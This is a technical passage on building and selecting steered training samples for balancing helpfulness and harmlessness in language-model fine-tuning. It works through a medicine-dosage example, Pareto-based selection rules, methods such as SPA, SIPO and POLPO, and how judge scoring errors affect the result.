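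In the ibuprofen example, suppose the fuller answers average 260 words and the cautious ones 90. Preference training could then teach the policy to write more words without teaching it which facts are useful. Plain sampling has this problem too. *RM-Distiller* (2026) points out that independently sampled pairs often differ widely in length, formatting and style, which reward models then learn as shortcuts. It uses a stronger model to produce closely matched pairs by refining responses. A developer could repair steered pairs in the same way, but the policy would then learn partly from another model's text.

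### How many prompts, and at what levels

To cover a trade-off, a developer needs prompts that aim at different positions on it, including some between the extremes. Rewording the same prompts doesn't add positions. RLCD's 16 harmlessness pairs mostly repeat one contrast in different words, so they aim at only two positions. Extreme answers may add nothing once low scores count as unacceptable, as in the earlier comparison of plain and steered sets.

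Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, used graded prompts to make training pairs for Mistral-7B. For the preferred response, they asked for an answer worth 10 out of 10. For the rejected response, they asked for an answer worth 3 in the first round of training, 5 in the next and 9 in the last, so that the two responses in each pair became harder to tell apart. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only the plain prompt. They had a practical reason not to use Mistral-7B as a judge, since it gave about 80% of responses the same score, 4 out of 5.

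The mathematical argument for the method assumes that asking for a given score makes responses of that quality more likely. To trade off conflicting objectives, the developer needs to know how far this is true and whether a prompt can produce a response at a chosen point on the trade-off.

Prompts move responses in the intended direction. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write steering prompts for 500 concepts and tested whether two Gemma 2 models could work each concept into fluent answers that still followed the user's instruction. Prompting scored 0.894 out of 2 on average. The next-best method, a light form of fine-tuning, scored 0.741, and the kind of activation steering described earlier scored 0.239. With prompting, the larger Gemma model scored about 1.07 and the smaller one about 0.71. The test measured how well a concept appeared in the answer, so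 it gives no evidence that a prompt can set an exact amount of it.

Steering prompts are much less precise at setting the balance between objectives. In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) wrote numerical weights for helpfulness and humour into the prompt, moving from all helpfulness to all humour in steps of 0.2. The responses scored well on the two reward models but were poorly spread along the Pareto front. Luo and colleagues suggest that models are poor at judging the relative importance of objectives when one prompt contains them all. Methods that trained on the two objectives gave smooth, evenly spread fronts, though generally with lower scores.

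Putting preferences in the prompt still helped in the paper's other tests. When each question came with four preferences, including them in the prompt raised the share of a Qwen3 model's responses that scored at least 3 out of 5 on all four from 43% to 70%.

Asking for exact scores works even less well. In *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave two small models a scale from 0 to 4 and a target score for each of five attributes, such as helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. They counted only cases where the model had missed the target without the instruction. Prompting hit all five targets in 2 to 9% of these cases. Their own method, which adjusts the model's internal state as it writes, did so in 7 to 31%.

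Hitting five scores at once is a strict test, but prompting hardly reduced the average distance from the target. Across all eight combinations of model, dataset and target, it lowered the summed error over the five attributes by at most 0.10, from starting values between 1.57 and 3.65.

A developer should therefore expect graded prompts to put responses in roughly the right order, with some prompts producing nearly the same scores. These models did not follow numbers such as "70% helpful" precisely, so ordinary words like "somewhat more" will probably work as well. Imprecise prompts are acceptable because the scoring step measures where each response falls, regardless of its prompt. Four positions are a reasonable start for two objectives. If the scores leave a gap, the developer can add a prompt or take more samples from the prompts on either side of it.

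### Side effects on other attributes

A prompt can also change attributes that it doesn't mention. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured this by asking models to rewrite texts. They scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, which makes it a point in four dimensions. The original text is at z₀, the requested rewrite at z\* and the actual rewrite at ẑ. They split the error, z\* − ẑ, into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it:

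miscalibration = (part along the request) / ‖z\* − z₀‖

side effects = (part at right angles) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Suppose the target is a 0.4 increase in reading difficulty with no change in formality, but the rewrite raises difficulty by 0.3 and formality by 0.4. The miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The text has moved a distance of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the side effects are 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

Larger models were better at judging the amount. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and 0.455 for one with 70 billion. Side effects barely improved with size, and even the best Llama model had a median side effect score of 0.718.

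The side effects partly follow correlations in ordinary writing. Models asked only to make a text harder to read also made it more formal. The median error was 0.535 for requests that went against this correlation, such as making a text harder to read but less formal, and 0.404 for requests that followed it. Asking for a fuller but equally careful answer about medicines may be difficult for the same reason, if full answers and careful answers seldom go together in the model's training data.

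Better prompts helped only a little. More specific instructions brought the amount of change closer to the request, and telling the model to change nothing else reduced side effects in some versions, but they remained large. Sampling several rewrites and keeping the best one worked better. With four attempts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. Gains after that were slow, with each doubling of the number of attempts lowering the error by no more than 0.031.

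This suits a procedure that already samples responses and selects among them. The developer should record each response's length, tone and format alongside its objective scores, and prefer candidates that reach the desired trade-off without changing those other features. Such candidates are easier to find with two samples per prompt than with one.

### Who writes the prompts and how to assign them

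Cui and colleagues used both hand-written and generated prompts as the random principles in UltraFeedback (2023). They wrote one principle for each aspect of behaviour, such as honesty or helpfulness, and had GPT-4 write ten more based on it. For each instruction, they drew four models from their pool and chose the set of principles according to the instruction's source dataset.

This gave variety, but two responses to the same instruction came from different models and could have different principles, so a difference in their scores might be due to either. One honesty principle was to use words such as "I guess" and "perhaps" when unsure, and another was to end with a line such as "Confidence: 80%". If a later training set pairs a response containing a confidence line with the bare instruction, the policy learns to add a confidence score that nobody requested. Anyone who reuses the data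 should check whether the principle is still in the prompt, and remove such lines if it isn't.

Having a model write the prompts saves effort when there are hundreds of topics, as in AXBENCH. For four positions on one trade-off, a developer can write the prompts by hand in minutes and more easily keep their wording matched. A model can then suggest paraphrases, which the developer edits so that all four prompts change in the same way.

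It seems better to use every position for every question and draw only the wording at random, with the same paraphrase across all positions for a given question. Drawing the whole prompt at random for each sample limits the quirks of any one wording to a small share of the data, but it leaves some questions with no cautious candidate and others with no full one.

Some samples should have no steering prompt. They show where the policy's answers normally cluster and contain no trace of an instruction. Yang and colleagues, Cui and colleagues, and the 2024 work on graded prompts all steered every response, so their results don't indicate what share to leave unsteered. Two samples from each of four prompts, plus two unsteered samples, make ten candidates per question, a fifth of them unsteered. A developer who expects to train mostly on ordinary answers could reasonably include a larger share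 of unsteered samples.

### Four prompts for the medicine question

The four instructions used earlier for the ibuprofen question break the rule on matched wording. "Stick to the information in a package leaflet", for example, also limits the sources and invites the stiff language of a leaflet. A matched set can use one template:

"Answer the user's question about medicines. Where being useful and avoiding harm conflict, [stance]. Keep your usual length, tone and format."

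The four prompts fill the gap with:

1. "avoiding harm comes first"
2. "avoiding harm counts somewhat more"
3. "being useful counts somewhat more"
4. "being useful comes first"

All four prompts tell the model to answer the question, which should discourage irrelevant replies. The last sentence may limit side effects, though the rewriting tests suggest that it won't remove them. Unlike RLCD's negative prompts, none of them requests a harmful answer, which should lower the risk of inherited traits.

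Before using the set, the developer can run a pilot with 20 samples per prompt and 20 plain samples. The scorer should see only the plain prompt. These results are invented:

| Stance | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain prompt) | 5.6 | 7.9 | 120 |
| Avoiding harm comes first | 3.9 | 8.9 | 95 |
| Avoiding harm counts somewhat more | 5.4 | 8.1 | 118 |
| Being useful counts somewhat more | 7.2 | 6.8 | 140 |
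| Being useful comes first | 8.1 | 5.0 | 260 |

If the scores under each prompt have a standard deviation of about 0.8, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.8 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.25, so a difference of less than about 0.5 could be chance. The first two prompts are meant to raise harmlessness, and the others are meant to raise helpfulness. "Avoiding harm counts somewhat more" raises harmlessness by only 0.2, so the developer should drop it. The plain samples already cover that part of the trade-off.

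The prompt "Being useful comes first" moves the right score but more than doubles the length of the answers. The developer can compare its shorter answers with plain answers of similar length, as Singhal and colleagues did. If most of the gain in helpfulness disappears, the prompt is mainly producing longer answers and needs rewriting. Reading a few samples from each prompt will also reveal stock openings, such as RLCD's "Thank you" and "Sorry".

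Twenty samples on one question test the prompts only on that question. A second pilot that takes one sample per prompt on each of 20 different medicine questions shows whether the effect carries over to other questions, such as those where the fullest answer is also the safest.

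## Scoring the candidates and choosing what to train on

Once each candidate has a score for every objective, the developer chooses which ones to train on, and that choice sets the trade-off the policy learns. In the earlier comparison of plain and steered sets, the four steered responses scored (9, 3), (7.5, 6.5), (5.5, 8) and (2, 9.5) for helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose the developer draws two more samples, a muddled answer that scores (5, 6) and a vague one that scores (2, 7).

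| Candidate | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average | Candidates that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very full | 9 | 3 | 6 | None |
| Balanced | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7 | None |
| Guarded | 5.5 | 8 | 6.75 | None |
| Near-refusal | 2 | 9.5 | 5.75 | None |
| Muddled | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | Balanced, guarded |
| Vague | 2 | 7 | 4.5 | Guarded, near-refusal |

A developer who selects by average score would choose the balanced answer. One who ranks by harmlessness and uses helpfulness only to break ties would choose the near-refusal. One who requires a harmlessness score of at least 7 and then takes the most helpful remaining answer would choose the guarded answer. Fine-tuning on the answers each rule selects across thousands of questions would produce three quite different policies from the same candidates.

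The guarded answer has the same scores as one of the plain samples in that comparison, so the steering prompts add nothing on this question with a threshold of 7. Lowering the threshold to 6.5 lets in the balanced answer, which is two points more helpful than any plain sample.

Pareto dominance can supply training pairs without a threshold or weights. The four original candidates yield no pairs, because none dominates another. The six candidates yield four pairs, listed in the last column of the table. In each of the other eleven possible pairs, one answer is more helpful and the other more harmless.

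The four pairs train the policy to avoid muddled and vague answers, but not to choose between balanced and guarded ones. The guarded answer wins two of the pairs and the very full answer appears in none because of where the two weak samples happened to fall. Steering prompts that spread the candidates neatly along the front will produce few dominance pairs. Taking a second sample from each prompt should produce more, since two answers with the same stance are likely to differ mainly in quality.

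### Weighted sums

Each candidate's score is a weighted sum, w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness. Of these six, the near-refusal scores highest when w is below 0.3, the guarded answer between 0.3 and 0.43, the balanced answer between 0.43 and 0.7, and the very full answer above 0.7. The top candidate changes when w moves from 0.4 to 0.45 but stays the same from 0.45 to 0.65, so a developer should check which responses a weight selects before relying on it.

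Some reasonable answers can't have the highest weighted sum under any weight. Suppose the only candidates are the near-refusal, the very full answer and a middling one at (5.5, 6). None dominates another. The middling answer beats the near-refusal only if w is above 0.5, and beats the very full answer only if w is below 0.46, so no weight meets both conditions. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this happens wherever the front curves inwards. It adds that two very different responses can have the same weighted sum, so training on the top scorers may mix conflicting kinds of answer.

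Their alternative first sorts the data into layers. The first layer is the Pareto front, the second is the front of what remains, and so on. From the top few layers they take the 100 examples nearest to a line through score space. The line starts at the ideal point, which combines the best score on each objective, and runs through a point that depends on the weights:

lowest score + weight × (highest score − lowest score), for each objective.

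For the six candidates and equal weights, the ideal point is (9, 9.5) and the line runs through (5.5, 6.25). Ranking by distance alone would put the muddled answer first, at 0.16 from the line, which is why the candidates have to be sorted into layers beforehand. Within the first layer, the balanced answer is closest, at 1.18, followed by the guarded answer at 1.28.

With Llama-2 7B on helpfulness and harmlessness, Gu and colleagues reached a hypervolume of 0.75, compared with 0.63 for the next-best method, and used less than half the computing time. In a comparison that left out their method's second round of training on newly sampled responses, they chose the same number of examples by weighted sum instead. These models produced broken or repetitive text about as rarely (6.7% of responses, against 6.1%), so the low rate seems to come from the small, high-scoring training set. But the weighted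 sum left gaps in the Pareto front.

Sorting the whole dataset at once favours questions that are easy to answer both safely and well. A developer who has several candidates for each question can avoid this by sorting each question's candidates separately.

### Putting harmlessness first

SPA, which Huang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, gives one objective strict priority. The primary objective is harmlessness or honesty and the secondary one is helpfulness. In detail, the model takes these steps:

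1. It samples three or five responses to each question and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10 on both objectives.
2. It reads all the responses with their scores, writes one refined response that should improve on them, and scores that too.
3. A consistency filter keeps the question only if the refined response scores higher than every sample on both objectives.
4. A second filter drops the question if the covariance determinant of its scores is zero or above a limit. The limits they tried ran from 10 to 50.
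5. The remaining responses form pairs. The response with the higher primary score wins, and the secondary score breaks ties. A pair counts only if the differences on the two objectives, ignoring signs, add up to at least a set margin, for which they tried 2, 3 and 4.

The model then trains on the pairs with a weighted version of SimPO. For one pair, the loss is

−v · log σ( (β/|y⁺|) · log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) · log π(y⁻ | x) − γ ),

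where |y| is a response's length in tokens, σ is the logistic function, β sets the scale and γ is the lead that the preferred response should have. The weight v is (Δ / mean Δ)^α, where Δ is the absolute difference between the two responses' total scores and the mean runs over the training batch. With α = 2, a pair whose gap is twice the average counts four times as much as an average pair.

Several of these rules work better with tightly clustered samples than with widely spread ones. To pass the consistency filter with the six candidates above, a refined response would need to score more than 9 for helpfulness and more than 9.5 for harmlessness, which few answers to a risky question could do. A sample that scores 10 on either objective rules out the question, because no response can score higher. The second filter directly penalizes spread. The four original candidates have a determinant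 of 6.2, but adding the two weak ones raises it to about 10.8, which exceeds the strictest limit.

The pair rule can also prefer the wrong answer. It ranks the vague answer above the balanced one because their safety scores are 7 and 6.5, although the balanced answer is 5.5 points more helpful. Their total scores are 9 and 14, the largest gap among the six, so this pair would get the greatest weight in the loss. Whole-number scores make this error less common by turning near-ties into ties. Huang and colleagues aim to reach a safety threshold before improving helpfulness, but the pair rule has no threshold. Adding one would remove the problem, because helpfulness could then decide between any two answers that pass.

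Huang and colleagues prove that the weighted sum λ × harmlessness + helpfulness ranks candidates in the same order as strict priority once λ is large enough. If both scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, any λ above 9 is enough, because one extra point of harmlessness then outweighs the largest possible difference in helpfulness.

Llama-3.1-8B was trained on data from 300 questions and tested on 500 others, with GPT-4o as the judge. SafeRLHF and WildGuard are sets of safety-related questions.

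| Training on the selected data | SafeRLHF: harmlessness | SafeRLHF: helpfulness | WildGuard: harmlessness | WildGuard: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.62 | 5.23 | 8.22 | 6.09 |
| Supervised, preferred responses only | 9.68 | 5.57 | 9.79 | 3.20 |
| DPO | 9.96 | 5.80 | 8.35 | 5.93 |
| SimPO | 9.87 | 6.98 | 8.92 | 5.45 |
| Weighted SimPO (full SPA) | 9.90 | 7.14 | 8.85 | 6.22 |

On SafeRLHF, SPA raised helpfulness by almost two points and harmlessness from 9.62 to 9.90. On WildGuard, it raised helpfulness only slightly. Supervised training on the preferred responses moved the WildGuard model much closer to near-refusals, which is the risk of a rule that puts harmlessness first.

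The joint improvement did not always carry over to new questions. When the model trained on SafeRLHF data answered WildGuard questions, harmlessness rose to 9.29 but helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26. On a third set, JailbreakTrigger, both scores rose.

Huang and colleagues also trained on pairs ranked by a weighted sum, with harmlessness given 60 to 90% of the weight. At 90%, harmlessness on SafeRLHF matched SPA's 9.90, but helpfulness was only 6.17. These runs seem to have left out the refined response, so the difference may not be due to strict priority. Removing SPA's two filters lowered both scores by more than 0.1, which suggests that the filters account for only part of the gain.

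Huang and colleagues used steering prompts only in the honesty runs, so none of these harmlessness results involved them. The sampling temperature was 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The honesty prompt asked for the primary objective directly by telling the model to admit its limits and point out users' mistakes. No ablation separates the effect of the prompt from that of temperature. The SafeRLHF gains therefore show what scoring, refinement and selection can do with fairly ordinary samples, but not how much steering prompts would add.

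### Responses that beat both sides of a conflict

Among the six candidates, the muddled answer is more helpful than the vague one but less harmless, so which of the two is preferred depends on the objective. The guarded answer is better than either of them on both objectives. SIPO, the method of Li and colleagues, searches for a response like this for each conflicting pair.

When two objectives prefer different responses in a pair, their DPO losses push the policy in opposite directions. Let z be β times the change since the start of training in the log ratio of the first response's probability to the second's. The objective that favours the first response has the loss −log σ(z), and the one that favours the second has −log σ(−z). With equal weights, the total loss is lowest at z = 0, where the two responses' relative probability is the same as before training.

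Li and colleagues tested the effect of conflict by training on equally large datasets in which 0, 30, 60 or 90% of the pairs conflicted. More conflict gave worse Pareto fronts, and at 90% one method hardly improved on the untrained model. However, removing conflicts usually narrowed the range of trade-offs that the fronts covered.

SIPO blends DPO models, one for each objective, to produce rewrites of the original responses, and uses the DPO models' probabilities to score them. A rewrite passes only if it scores above both original responses on each objective and on several mixtures of the two objectives. If more than one passes, SIPO keeps the one with the highest average score. It then pairs the chosen rewrite with each original response for training.

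SIPO improved average reward-model scores on BeaverTails by 2.1 for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness compared with earlier methods. Replacing the filter with a random choice of rewrites hurt results more than leaving out the rewriting. On HelpSteer, the version without the filter sometimes did worse than blending the DPO models with no further training. SIPO did not improve results when Li and colleagues applied it to pairs that did not conflict.

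Steering prompts could replace the blended models in the sampling step, which would remove the need to train a model for each objective. Li and colleagues did not try this, and the filter would still need a source of scores.

### Pareto ranking in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the selection rule becomes a rule for assigning credit within each group of responses. Several methods from 2026 base that credit on dominance.

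Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, sort each group into ranks. Rank 1 is the Pareto front, and rank 2 is the front of what remains. A response's advantage is

(number of ranks − rank + 1) + β · (r − 0.5),

where r is the response's weighted sum, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within its rank, and β is at most 1. A lower-ranked response can therefore never receive more credit than a higher-ranked one.

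*GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing method that computes a separate advantage for each objective and drops any response that is above the group's average on one objective and below it on another. The table shows both approaches applied to the six candidates, with equal weights and β = 1 for the ranking formula.

| Candidate | Advantage from Pareto ranking | Helpfulness against average | Harmlessness against average | Dropped for conflict? |
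|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very full | 1.7 | Above | Below | Yes |
| Balanced | 2.5 | Above | Below | Yes |
| Guarded | 2.3 | Above | Above | No |
| Near-refusal | 1.5 | Below | Above | Yes |
| Muddled | 1.5 | Below | Below | No |
| Vague | 0.5 | Below | Above | Yes |

The ranking formula still works for the four original candidates. They all share rank 1, so only the weighted sum separates them, and the developer's weights determine the trade-off.

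Li, Qian and colleagues tested the formula on models that solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, where the objectives were a correct answer and few calls to the interpreter. With a weight of 0.6 on accuracy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 80.0% of MATH-500 with 0.9 calls per problem when Pareto ranking was used, and 77.0% with 1.0 calls when it was not. With a weight of 0.2, the model solved 71.5% with 0.6 calls, so ranking did not remove the need to choose weights. Li and colleagues suggest that unnecessary calls introduce noise and make the model less accurate. If so, their two objectives are partly aligned, and improving both is easier than it would be for helpfulness and harmlessness.

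GPDPO makes use of some responses that the conflict rule drops. It adds a preference loss on every dominance pair that includes at least one dropped response. In the example, this covers three of the four pairs. It excludes guarded over muddled because neither answer was dropped. With only the original four candidates, the conflict rule drops all of them and there are no dominance pairs to use.

Whether the conflict rule keeps a response also depends on the other responses in its group. The rule drops the guarded answer from the original group of four, where its helpfulness is below average, but keeps it in the group of six. Xu and colleagues measured this effect by holding certain responses fixed while enlarging their groups from 4 responses to 64. With two rewards, the decision changed for 16% of the fixed responses.

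They trained models to call software tools, rewarding correct calls and longer reasoning, and tested them on the 597 questions of API-Bank. GPDPO raised accuracy from 62.48% to 64.99% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 64.66% to 66.00% for one with 4 billion. The models answered 15 and 8 more questions correctly, in a single run each, so the gain of 8 could easily be chance. When they ordered the recovered pairs by total reward instead of dominance, the smaller model's accuracy was 61.81%, lower than with no recovered pairs.

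Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, treat the dominance pairs as an incomplete ranking. Their method, POLPO, gives each response the score s = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], as in DPO. A standard statistical model then turns the scores into probabilities for complete rankings. It fills the places from the top, choosing each response with a probability proportional to eˢ among those still left. The loss is

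−log (total probability of all rankings that agree with every dominance pair).

For the six candidates, 96 of the 720 possible rankings agree with the four dominance pairs. Training raises the total probability of these 96 without favouring any one of them. The very full answer appears in no pair, so its score cancels out. The original four candidates have no dominance pairs, so all 24 of their rankings qualify. The total probability of these rankings is already 1, so the loss is zero and the policy learns nothing. Yamashita and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation and call for sampling strategies that produce more dominance pairs.

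The objectives in the POLPO experiments were mostly tests that a program either passes or fails. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters trained with POLPO passed every test on 44.7% of problems. GRPO reached 42.5% when the reward was the share of tests passed, but only 40.5% when dominance set the advantages, so ranking by dominance was not enough by itself to produce POLPO's gain. On one instruction-following benchmark, ordinary DPO on the dominance pairs scored 61.0%, close to POLPO's 61.3%.

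In a smaller experiment, they trained a simple policy to write programs that label the multiples of 3 and 11 among the numbers from 1 to 60. When the reward was the share of correct outputs, the programs got 98% of the numbers right on average but had only a 0.03% chance of correctly labeling 33, the first multiple of both. POLPO raised that chance to over 99%. A high average of helpfulness and harmlessness scores could likewise hide a policy that reliably fails on one kind of question.

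One program can pass every test, so these objectives can all be met at once, unlike helpfulness and harmlessness, where the fullest answer to a risky question may necessarily be less safe. Candidates from well-chosen steering prompts may give GPDPO and POLPO little training signal, for the same reason that the original four give them none. Sampling repeatedly from each prompt would help, as would weights like those in the ranking formula.

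### An experiment without a Pareto improvement

Good candidates and a sensible selection rule may still fail to improve both objectives. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested this on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model acts through simulated tools. In one task, the model must increase a patient's dose of diabetes medicine but isn't told the amount. Guessing the dose completes the task unsafely, while checking the records and asking for the amount is safe and still fairly helpful.

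Plaut ran 27 models on every task and collected 3,888 records of their actions. Two judge models scored each record from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Plaut then built three sets of pairs from records whose scores differed by at least 2 points, using the safety score for one set, the helpfulness score for another and the average of the two for the third. Plaut used DPO to train four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on one set or on two in turn.

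The selection rule determined how safe and helpful each model became. Training on safety pairs made the models much safer but less helpful, and they kept 84% of the safety gain after further training on helpfulness pairs. Across all training methods, changes in safety and helpfulness fell close to one descending line, which accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training on the average of the two objectives only produced another point on that line. Plaut found no clear Pareto improvement, although some models in the pool, such as GPT-5.1, did well on both objectives.

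Every pair ranked by average is also a dominance pair, meaning that the preferred record scores higher on both safety and helpfulness. The averages differ by at least 2, so the two scores together differ by at least 4 points. Neither score can differ by more than 3, so the preferred record must be better by at least one point on each. Conflicting labels therefore cannot explain the result. The trade-off was also absent from the training records, where safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated (R² = 0.01).

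Other explanations are possible. The average produced only 2,093 pairs with one judge and 3,580 with the other, compared with more than 10,000 for each single objective. Plaut trained on them for three passes instead of one, but repeating pairs is not equivalent to having more of them. The training used low-rank adaptation, which changes a model through a small set of added weights, and all the tasks came from one benchmark. Most of the records came from other models, so the best records may have shown skills that the trained models lacked.

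That last difference gives some reason to expect better results from steering prompts, because the policy itself generated every candidate. Still, the experiment shows that a policy won't necessarily move to the Pareto front just because its training data contain responses there. SPA and SIPO improved both objectives in some tests, but both added rewritten responses, and neither tested agents. A developer should measure the trained policy on both objectives, because a gain on one may come with a loss on the other.

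### Judge errors

All these selection rules depend on the scores, and spreading the candidates more widely makes them easier for a judge to rank correctly despite scoring errors. If random errors in each score have a standard deviation of 0.5, two responses whose true scores differ by half a point will be ranked in the wrong order about 24% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for a two-point difference.

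Dominance pairs are still unreliable because the scorer has to get both comparisons right. The balanced answer beats the muddled one by only half a point on harmlessness, so the scorer would miss that pair about a quarter of the time. The near-refusal and the vague answer are equally helpful, so random errors would make it miss that pair half the time. Picking the highest score also favours candidates that were scored too high by chance. Among ten equally good candidates, the winner's score will be about 0.8 points too high on average.

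Consistent errors are worse because more data does not average them out. If a judge overrates the harmlessness of balanced-sounding answers by half a point, the balanced answer passes a threshold of 7 when it should fail. Making the same mistake on every question would shift the whole policy. Steering prompts may make such errors more likely by producing kinds of answers that the judge rarely scores.

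Huang and colleagues ordered 400 WildGuard samples from the least to the most variable scores and compared the scores of a small Mistral model with those of GPT-4o. Agreement between the two judges dropped sharply once the comparison included more than the least variable 32% of the samples, so they discard questions whose scores vary too much.

That reasoning fits their harmlessness runs, where the samples came from one prompt, so a wide spread in scores may well mean that the scorer was inconsistent. With steering prompts, a wide spread may instead mean that the prompts worked, and the filter would then discard the most useful questions. It would be better to score each response twice, or with two judges, and discard questions where the scores for the same response disagree.

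Errors also get past filters that look strict. The responses that passed SIPO's filter on BeaverTails were supposed to beat both originals on both objectives, but a separate reward model scored them 0.4 points lower on helpfulness, on average, than the more helpful originals. The DPO models used for filtering had learned from the same preference data as the policy, so they provided little independent check.

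Each judge needs its own threshold, because judges can score the same model differently. GPT-4o gave the untrained Llama model 9.62 for harmlessness on SafeRLHF, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave it 8.52. With a threshold of 9, a typical answer would pass with one judge and fail with the other. Both judges' scores still showed that SPA improved both objectives. Preferably, people would set each threshold by reading the responses that score just above and below it. In Huang and colleagues' own check, GPT-4o's preferences matched those of human raters in 76 to 94% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and objective.

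Judges can even disagree about which of two models is safer. In Plaut's data, one judge rated GPT-4.1 slightly safer than the smaller GPT-4.1 nano (1.77 against 1.67), while the other rated it clearly less safe (1.34 against 1.72). Plaut therefore tested each model with the judge that had not scored its training data, so that a model could not do well merely by learning one judge's quirks.

The wording of a rubric also matters, because a rubric for one objective can reward another. ToolEmu's original helpfulness rubric in effect measured whether the agent had completed the task safely, and Plaut removed every mention of safety. If a developer leaves such an overlap in place, a cautious answer gets credit for caution in both scores. An equal-weight sum then favours caution more than the developer intended, and some real conflicts between the objectives look like dominance.

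## Fine-tuning on the responses without the steering prompts

After selection, the developer has user prompts, each with one or more responses that the policy wrote under a steering prompt. The developer then deletes the steering prompts, so the responses become examples of how to answer the user prompt alone. If the steering prompts stayed in, the policy would be trained to answer under each instruction, which it can already do.

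### What supervised fine-tuning aims at

Suppose a share λₖ of the samples for a question comes from steering prompt sₖ, and the shares add up to 1. Once the steering prompts are gone, the samples follow a single distribution, the mixture

m(y | x) = Σₖ λₖ π₀(y | x, sₖ),

where π₀ is the model that wrote them. Selection then keeps some responses more often than others. If a(x, y) is the chance of keeping response y, the training data follow

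q(y | x) = a(x, y) · m(y | x) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the share of all samples that the developer keeps. Supervised fine-tuning maximises the average of log π(y | x) over these data, and that average equals

−H(q) − KL(q ‖ π).

H(q) is the entropy of q, which measures its randomness and does not depend on the policy. Training can therefore reduce only the KL term, which reaches zero when π = q. The ideal result is a policy that reproduces the selected mixture, including its proportions.

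Filtering for harmlessness can remove most of the risky answers but also make the most cautious stance the most common in the training data. Suppose four steering prompts supply equal numbers of responses, and the developer keeps every response that scores at least 6.5 for harmlessness. If 5% of the very full answers pass, along with 50% of the balanced ones, 90% of the guarded ones and 95% of the near-refusals, then near-refusals make up 40% of the training data and balanced answers only 21%. The developer can avoid this by keeping only the most helpful answer that passes for each question.

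A language model has to produce the mixture one token at a time. Before selection, the target for token t is

m(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) = Σₖ wₖ · π₀(yₜ | x, sₖ, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

where wₖ is the probability that prompt sₖ produced the text so far. At the first token, wₖ equals λₖ. If the response opens with "Please speak to your pharmacist before taking anything", the weight of the most cautious prompt rises towards 1, and the rest of the response follows that stance. A policy that has learned the mixture well therefore picks a stance at random in its opening words and then sticks to it.

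### The cost of training on every stance

The four steered candidates from the earlier comparison scored (9, 3), (7.5, 6.5), (5.5, 8) and (2, 9.5). A policy trained equally on all four would give each kind of answer a quarter of the time, with mean scores of (6, 6.75). Training on only the middle two, the balanced and guarded answers, would raise both means, to (6.5, 7.25).

This happens because a mixture's mean score is a weighted average of its parts' scores, and the front through these four candidates bulges outwards. Answers near the middle of the front therefore beat an average of the extremes. An even mix of very full answers and near-refusals would score (5.5, 6.25), which the balanced answer also beats on both objectives.

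If the front curved inwards, a mixture of answers could have a better mean score than a middling answer, but each user gets only one answer. With all four stances in the training data, a quarter of users would get a near-refusal, and another quarter would get an answer that scores only 3 for harmlessness.

Selecting a single response per question does not entirely prevent mixing, because the policy generalises across similar questions. Suppose noise in the scores leads the developer to select a balanced answer about ibuprofen and a near-refusal about naproxen, a closely related painkiller. The policy may then learn to give either kind of answer to both questions. To check for this, the developer should count how many of the selected responses on each topic came from each steering prompt. A difference between topics is harmless if the developer intended it, since the policy can recognise the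 topic from the question. For example, the developer may want more cautious answers to questions about overdoses.

### Preference pairs that the plain policy rarely produces

Preference optimisation has a different difficulty because it trains on comparisons between responses. Suppose that under the plain prompt, the policy gives a very full answer once in 10,000 samples and a certain cautious answer once in 10. The developer wants fuller answers, so they mark the full one as preferred in the training pair. Before training, the full answer is 1/1000 as likely as the cautious one.

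DPO's loss depends only on how much this ratio has changed since training began. If training multiplies the ratio by 100, the loss falls as much as it would for two responses that started out equally likely, but the cautious answer is still ten times as likely as the full one. Training can also lower the loss by the same amount without making full answers more common, by making the cautious answer 100 times rarer. The probability removed from the cautious answer can then go to answers that appear in no pair, including bad ones.

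SimPO does not compare the policy with a frozen copy, so a preferred response that the policy rarely produces starts with a lower score than the rejected one. Suppose the preferred response averages a log-probability of −1.2 per token and the rejected one −0.6, with β = 2 and γ = 1. The quantity inside the logistic function is then 2 × (−1.2 + 0.6) − 1 = −2.2, which gives the pair an update weight of 0.90, compared with 0.73 for a pair with equal averages. SimPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs where the policy without a steering prompt most favours the rejected response. This helps make rare answers common, but the largest updates come from the text least like the policy's own.

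A developer can reduce both problems by first running supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so that they are no longer rare when preference optimisation starts from the resulting model. Pairing two responses from the same steering prompt also helps, since both are usually about equally unlikely under the plain prompt. The developer can check this from their importance ratios.

### Earlier uses of prompt removal

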